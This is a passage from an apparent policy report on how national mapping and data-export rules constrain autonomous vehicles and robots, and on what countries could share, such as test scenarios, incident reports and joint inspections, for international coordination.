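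Robots that work indoors need little data about particular places, and a developer can rent a room in any country and record how cloth bends and slips. Even a perfect scan of the room would not make touch easier to simulate. A Niantic Spatial manager told ASCE that splats show a machine what the world looks like, while properties such as friction belong in a separate physics model.

Kitchens, plugs and packaging still vary from country to country. A developer can buy the foreign appliances and build a mock kitchen in its own country, but it could not recreate Chongqing's traffic there.

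Indoor robots need to know their way around, but many can build their own floor plan as they move. They use simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which Parikh lists as one of the simpler kinds of geospecific model. The customer has a reason to allow the scan because they want the robot to work.

Mapping law probably doesn't cover most of the data that robots record indoors. China's surveying law, read naturally, doesn't apply to the contents of a home, and South Korea's export ban concerns surveys by public bodies. India's 1-metre threshold could in theory apply to a precise plan of a warehouse, but it limits positional accuracy, and a plan measured from the robot's charging dock need not record where on Earth the warehouse is. Privacy law and China's rules on important data matter more, and a factory owner may also refuse to share recordings that reveal how a production line works.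 Domestic companies that make robots face most of these limits too.

### How much the controls bind each type of system

The ratings below are judgements based on this evidence. They apply to a foreign developer that wants its system to work in a country with strict mapping rules.

| System | What it needs from the place | Closest substitute | How much the controls bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi that uses an HD map | A current HD map and long supervised testing on the same streets | None that Waymo has adopted. Live perception could remove the need for the map but not for the testing | Tightly. The developer depends on a local partner for as long as the service runs |
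| Driver assistance without an HD map | Perhaps a few hundred hours of local driving | Public video and simulation at first, then in-country training with a licensed partner | Moderately. The rules add delay and cost, and the first version is likely to be worse |
| Delivery robot on streets | Kerbs, crossings and entrances, with positions | Maps that the robot makes itself, although making them may count as surveying | Tightly in China and India, much less where recording is free |
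| Drone | Rough 3D shapes for training, and pictures of the ground for finding its position | Satellite images and the 3D cities generated from them | Loosely for training, tightly for aerial surveys |
| Indoor robot | A floor plan that it can usually measure itself | Recordings from similar rooms anywhere | Hardly at all through mapping law |

A developer that doesn't plan to operate in the closed country is in a much easier position. It still loses something by being shut out, since in the studies by Demmler and Jaiswal the models that had seen more kinds of places made better predictions, and Chinese traffic would add many unfamiliar situations to a foreign developer's data. But the evidence suggests that its model would be a little worse at rare events, and the developer can recover part of the loss by recording in other crowded cities that allow it.

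## What do the controls do to international competition and coordination?

Some of the cities that allow recording now host developers from rival powers. In London, where Waymo and Wayve both operate, Baidu began road tests with Uber and Lyft in July 2026, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026). The two largest home markets are far less open. Foreign companies can't map Chinese streets themselves, and the American connected-vehicle rule keeps Chinese-controlled robotaxi services out of the United States. Chinese and American robotaxi companies therefore compete with each other mainly in third countries.

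### Where the developers work abroad

Chinese robotaxi companies have expanded furthest in the Gulf. WeRide, based in Guangzhou, has about 600 robotaxis in the Middle East, according to its results for the third quarter of 2026, and they cover most of central Abu Dhabi and Dubai. Uber users in two Dubai districts have been able to book Baidu's driverless cars since August, according to Gokulan's *No driver, no problem?* (2026). Pony.ai and Qatar's national transport company opened a driverless trial in Doha in September, according to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai Achieves Phased Progress in Doha Robotaxi Commercial Operations* (2026).

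Most of the European projects are still trials. Pony.ai has gone further than most. It began carrying passengers in Zagreb in April 2026 and started driverless rides for invited passengers in September. Its cars had driven more than 200,000 kilometres there by the end of October, according to its third-quarter results (2026). Momenta and Uber opened a pilot in Munich on 18 November (Monika, *Uber, Momenta launch Robotaxi pilot operation in Munich*, 2026). Only selected customers can ride, and a safety worker stays in the car (Rhein-Zeitung, *Robotaxis*, 2026). Baidu is testing in Switzerland with PostBus, the country's largest public transport operator (TechNode, *Baidu's Apollo Go begins Swiss road tests With PostBus autonomous service*, 2026).

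WeRide also runs a service in Singapore, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), and Momenta has named Japan as a target, according to Oral (2026) in the Turkish newspaper Dünya. Waymo has concentrated on American cities, but it is preparing a Tokyo service for 2027.

The Chinese companies rarely own the cars they run abroad. They supply the technology, while carmakers, ride-hailing platforms and local operators do the rest, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). Yang (2026) reports that Pony.ai's partners buy the cars and pay Pony.ai a licence fee for as long as they run them. Uber, an American company, is the main channel for this expansion. It works with Baidu, WeRide, Pony.ai and Momenta, none of which could run robotaxis in the United States.

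WeRide earned more than 90% of its third-quarter robotaxi revenue abroad, though its Middle Eastern cars make up about a quarter of its 2,300 robotaxis. Some of that revenue may have come from selling cars to partners rather than from fares.

### What data terms do host states set?

In September 2026 Spain's traffic authority gave the Chinese company WeRide, Uber and the fleet operator AVOMO a licence to test driverless cars on public roads. According to Monika's *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026*, WeRide provides the driving technology, Uber the passengers and AVOMO the local fleet. In its results, WeRide presents the licence as the start of its mapping work in Madrid. A Chinese company could therefore begin mapping a European capital with a road-testing licence, whereas a Spanish company that wanted to map Chongqing would have to hand the surveying to a Chinese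 licence holder.

Other hosts mostly want records that help them supervise safety:

- **Germany.** Under a 2021 law, the owner of a driverless car must store its positions, speeds and times of use, among other items, and give them to the vehicle authority on request. The authority may pass non-personal data to universities for research.
- **Singapore.** Trial vehicles have had to carry a data recorder since 2017.
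- **United Kingdom.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government make companies collect and share information, and it creates inspectors to investigate incidents.

These terms give the state some of the records and let the developer keep its own. European privacy law still limits what a Chinese company can send to China unblurred. The terms in the Gulf are harder to judge because the contracts are private.

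### Does one company end up with several models?

Training a separate model for each region would be very expensive because developers would have to repeat much of their research and development. WeRide spent 465 million yuan (about $70 million) on research and development in the third quarter, 1.45 times its revenue.

Public statements from Baidu and Pony.ai suggest one common core with local additions. Baidu launched its world model, Apollo World, in November 2026 and is using it to train robotaxis for its operations worldwide. The model can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of simulated driving a day, which Baidu equates to about three years of road testing by one car. It is unclear from this whether Baidu keeps a single driving model or adapts a copy for each region. Pony.ai's technology chief, Lou Tiancheng, calls the company's world model the key to launching quickly in China and abroad,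 according to Yang.

Momenta's preparation for Munich shows what a local addition can involve. According to DoNews (2026), the company sorted more than 10,000 potholes by size, outline, depth and edge wear. It then simulated them in different light and weather so that its world model could learn which a car should avoid and which it could drive over slowly. The article is very favourable to Momenta and gives no measurements of how well this worked.

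Tesla is the main exception, because it has had to train on its Chinese video inside China. The rules also work unevenly between Chinese and foreign developers. Let C stand for Chinese recordings and W for recordings from the rest of the world:

| Developer | What its model in China can learn from | What its model elsewhere can learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, with a licence or a licensed partner | C and W | C and W, if the model leaves China inside a finished car |
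| Foreign, with in-country training | C and W | W only, unless China lets the weights out |

A Chinese developer can transfer recordings made abroad to China, as far as foreign privacy law allows. It is less clear whether China's export exemption for algorithms built into finished cars also covers software updates sent to those cars later.

The Chinese advantage outside China depends on how much training on C improves a model's driving there. The improvement is probably modest, judging by the experiments on moving models between cities.

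Chinese robot makers face limits abroad too. EqualOcean (2026), a Chinese consultancy, reports that foreign customers are wary of sharing data and accepting system updates, so Chinese companies can't use real-world operation to improve their models as quickly as they do at home. Some companies have promised not to send footage from a robot's cameras back to their servers. EqualOcean doesn't measure the delay, and it blames weak technology and missing repair networks as well as data rules. Many foreign projects begin with only one or two machines, which wouldn't produce much data even without restrictions.

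### Can a small country bargain with its data?

A small country has little training data to withhold. Wayve needed about 500 hours of driving to adapt its software to the United States. If a country of five million people bans recording on its roads, a foreign developer loses that market but can replace nearly all the training data elsewhere.

Demanding local facilities is also riskier for a small country. Suppose a training centre costs $100 million. A company that expects to sell a million cars there would pay $100 per car, but one that expects to sell 10,000 would pay $10,000 per car and would probably stay away.

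Yew and colleagues compare today's AI deals to the concessions in which Middle Eastern states once gave foreign oil companies exclusive rights over territory. They acknowledge that the comparison is limited, since oil can be extracted only where it lies. That limit matters a lot for street recordings, because a carmaker shut out of one small country can learn most of the same things in a neighboring one.

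Small countries can instead offer faster deployment. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have robotaxi services before most of Europe, without a large supply of data, but the developer keeps the model. Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology a host receives and tracing where its data goes. A host could write both into a robotaxi contract, for example by asking for copies of the recordings and training for its engineers.

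Small states can also act together. Yew and colleagues cite the *AI Playbook for Small States*, which Singapore and Rwanda drew up in 2024 for a group of 108 countries, as an example of pooling demand and talent. A similar group could offer robotaxi companies one set of data terms for all its members, which would be worth more to a developer than access to any single member's roads.

Countries with large markets can demand much more from foreign companies. Tesla built a data centre and then a training centre in China, and Volkswagen formed a joint venture with a Chinese software company. The companies' interest in Chinese data is hard to separate from their interest in Chinese customers, but sales probably mattered more, since Tesla's fleet had already driven billions of miles elsewhere. Market size is not the only factor. South Korea, for example, dropped its demand for a Google data centre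 while the United States was threatening tariffs.

### Three forecasts

Some researchers expect each large state to end up with its own data, rules and AI. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* finds that data governance is fragmenting and that security is pushing governments towards strategic control. The evidence is the judgement of 19 senior practitioners in two workshops. The paper includes only themes that came up in both workshops and gives no probabilities for them. It presents its findings as a description of what is already happening, not a forecast.

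In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) expect access to AI to depend more on strategic interest and less on the market. They expect states to try to build up their own inputs to AI, such as chips, electricity, water, skilled workers and datasets, and to degrade their rivals'. They base this forecast on diagrams of cause and effect, and their growth curves are sketches of what they expect, not fits to data. They assume from the start that AI will become an instrument of national power and that states will compete for it.

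Their model is also a poor guide to mapping data in particular. One of its main measures of AI sovereignty is a ratio:

sovereignty = computing power the country controls ÷ all the computing power it uses

A country that controls 0.5 of the 2 zettaFLOPS it uses (a zettaFLOPS is 10²¹ calculations a second) scores 0.25, no matter how strictly it controls data about its streets. Clancy and Naugle count datasets among the inputs for new models, but they don't estimate how much a shortage of data would matter.

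Events up to late 2026 only partly fit this forecast. The American and Chinese robotaxi markets are closed to each other, but London, Dubai and Munich aren't divided in this way.

**An advantage for large home markets.** Zhang and colleagues expect countries with the leading infrastructure and data for world models to shape other countries' access. The best-known version of the argument that large home markets have an advantage dates from 2018, when Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese technology investor, compared China's position in data to Saudi Arabia's in oil. Matt Sheehan, then at the American think tank MacroPolo, replied in 2019 that quantity is only one measure of data, and that American companies had more diverse data because their users lived all over the world.

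Waymo's finding that its driving models improved with scale supports part of Lee's view, but the same amount of driving data can come from many countries. Robots may be different, because a country with many factories and machines could gather action data faster. China's training grounds haven't yet shown that they can do this well enough.

The controls may have little lasting effect, because methods spread. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses the industrial revolutions to argue that countries gain more from adopting a general technology widely than from inventing it first. If that holds for embodied AI, restricting access to recordings would matter less than having engineers and customers who can use the systems. Ding's evidence comes from a small number of historical cases.

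Data and software that have already crossed borders provide more direct evidence. NVIDIA trained a leading model on a Chinese company's open robot recordings, and Pony.ai took software developed in China to Zagreb. Information can also leak when the dataset itself does not. A practitioner in the workshops described a navigation app in Taiwan that showed accurate red-light countdowns, although the official signal timings were kept on protected government networks. The company had worked out the timings from where and when its users' vehicles stopped.

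So far, the third forecast fits driving software best. It fits geospecific models less well, because learning a method does not give anyone the current layout of central Seoul.

### Safety rules for automated driving

Governments have agreed most on vehicle safety. In June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva that has written common rules for cars for decades adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, with China's support (The Straits Times, *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulations require manufacturers to show how they manage safety, present evidence that the system is safe, and monitor and report on the cars after sale.

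The forum works through two treaties. Members of a 1958 agreement, such as Japan, Britain and the EU countries, accept one another's approvals for the rules they have signed up to. China, the United States and India belong only to a 1998 agreement, under which each country writes the common rules into its own law and checks cars itself. A German approval is therefore not enough to allow a car on the road in China.

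China's own mandatory standard for automated driving takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers both robotaxis and cars with a human backup driver. Automated systems will have to be as safe as human drivers, and manufacturers will have to tell buyers what their systems can't do. People must be able to switch the system on and off safely, and a car with a backup driver must check that the driver is ready to take over. The government drew up the standard after a fatal crash in 2025 involving a Xiaomi car in assisted driving mode.

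Both sets of rules specify what a manufacturer must prove, but neither gives it a right to transfer the evidence across a border. A company that tests in Shanghai will record video of every dangerous moment, and that video remains subject to China's mapping and export rules.

### Talks on car data

Germany, whose carmakers sell heavily in China, has pressed Beijing hardest on car data. During Chancellor Olaf Scholz's visit to Beijing in April 2024, the two governments signed a declaration of intent on automated and connected driving. That June, Germany's transport and digital minister, Volker Wissing, agreed with China's internet regulator to start a dialogue on data transfers. The European Commission launched its own talks with the regulator in August 2024. The talks cover non-personal data, and cars are one of the priority industries.

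These talks created places to complain and ask for clarification, but they didn't commit China to changing its mapping law. In February 2026, after European companies had objected that they couldn't tell which data counted as important, China published the tests for car data. The talks may have contributed to this, but the public record doesn't show whether they did. Even under the tests, a dataset large enough to train a world model still needs a security assessment, which is the hardest problem for AI developers.

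Trade agreements go further on paper:

| Agreement | What it promises on data | What a mapping law could rely on |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, a trade pact whose members include Japan, Canada and Britain | Companies may move data abroad for business, and members may not demand local servers | Exceptions for public policy and security. The chapter also leaves out information that governments hold, which could include an official base map |
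| RCEP, a pact of 15 Asia-Pacific countries, including China, Japan and South Korea | Much the same | A member may claim an essential security interest, and the others may not dispute it |
| US–South Korea free-trade agreement | Each side will "endeavor" to avoid unnecessary barriers to data flows | The promise is only to try |
| E-commerce text negotiated at the World Trade Organization, July 2024 | Nothing on moving data across borders | No exception needed |

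China has applied to join the CPTPP. Its ban on foreign investment in navigation maps would be hard to reconcile with the pact unless the other members accepted China's security justification for the ban or granted an exemption.

### What could countries share while raw data stays at home?

**Test scenarios** are the easiest thing to share, because a useful one needn't contain a real place. UN Regulation 157, the 2020 rule for cars that keep their own lane on motorways, shows how abstract a test can be. When a slower car cuts in ahead, the automated car must avoid a crash if the time left before impact is more than:

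t = v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

The formula works the same way in Germany and China. In it, v is the speed at which the gap is closing, in metres per second, 6 is the deceleration under hard braking, in metres per second squared, and 0.35 is a short delay in seconds. If the gap closes at 10 metres per second, t is about 1.2 seconds, so the car must cope with any vehicle that cuts in more than 12 metres ahead.

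Scenarios based on real drives raise a problem under mapping law. A file that reproduces an actual junction records its lanes and how they connect, which Notice 139 treats as geographic information. Anything generated from a large collection of Chinese video may also count as important data. Chinese contributors could avoid the mapping problem by moving each event onto an invented road, but they would still need the regulator to confirm that the result can be exported.

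Sharing crash and incident reports would show each country failures that its own fleets haven't had yet. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator has required operators of automated cars to report crashes, and it publishes much of what it receives. Chinese rules would hinder an exchange because they classify footage of police at an accident scene as "important data". Regulators could exchange written accounts that give relative positions, speeds and what the software detected, but leave out the video and the address.

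Aviation shows that more coordination is possible. After a China Eastern airliner crashed in 2022, American investigators helped to recover data from its flight recorders in Washington. But in 2025 China's aviation regulator refused to release an update on the investigation, arguing that this could endanger national security.

Mutual recognition of safety tests would spare a company from repeating the same tests in a second country. It would work best for tests on a closed track, such as emergency braking or handing control back to the driver, because the footage shows little except the track. European testing companies already work in China, so the expertise exists.

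Tests on public roads are much harder, because a foreign regulator would want to see the recordings behind a passing result, and China's guidelines count even remote viewing as export. Also, if a robotaxi relies on an HD map, its approval in Munich is weak evidence of how it will drive with a different map in Guangzhou. One solution is for a Chinese laboratory to run the foreign system on local recordings and send back only the scores. But the developer would have to trust that laboratory with its software, and the company holding the recordings could be a competitor such as Baidu.

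**Joint inspection of data centres** could address the fear that a company will break its promises about where data goes. There is a precedent in accounting. For years China refused to let American inspectors examine the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly on grounds of state secrecy. In 2022, when those companies faced removal from American stock exchanges, it let the inspectors review the papers in Hong Kong.

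Inspecting street data would be more delicate, because China's secrecy rules and Notice 139 could stop foreign inspectors from opening the raw recordings. Inspectors could still learn a lot from records of who opened which files, how much data left the building and which models were trained on the recordings. Companies that export car data from China already have to keep activity logs.
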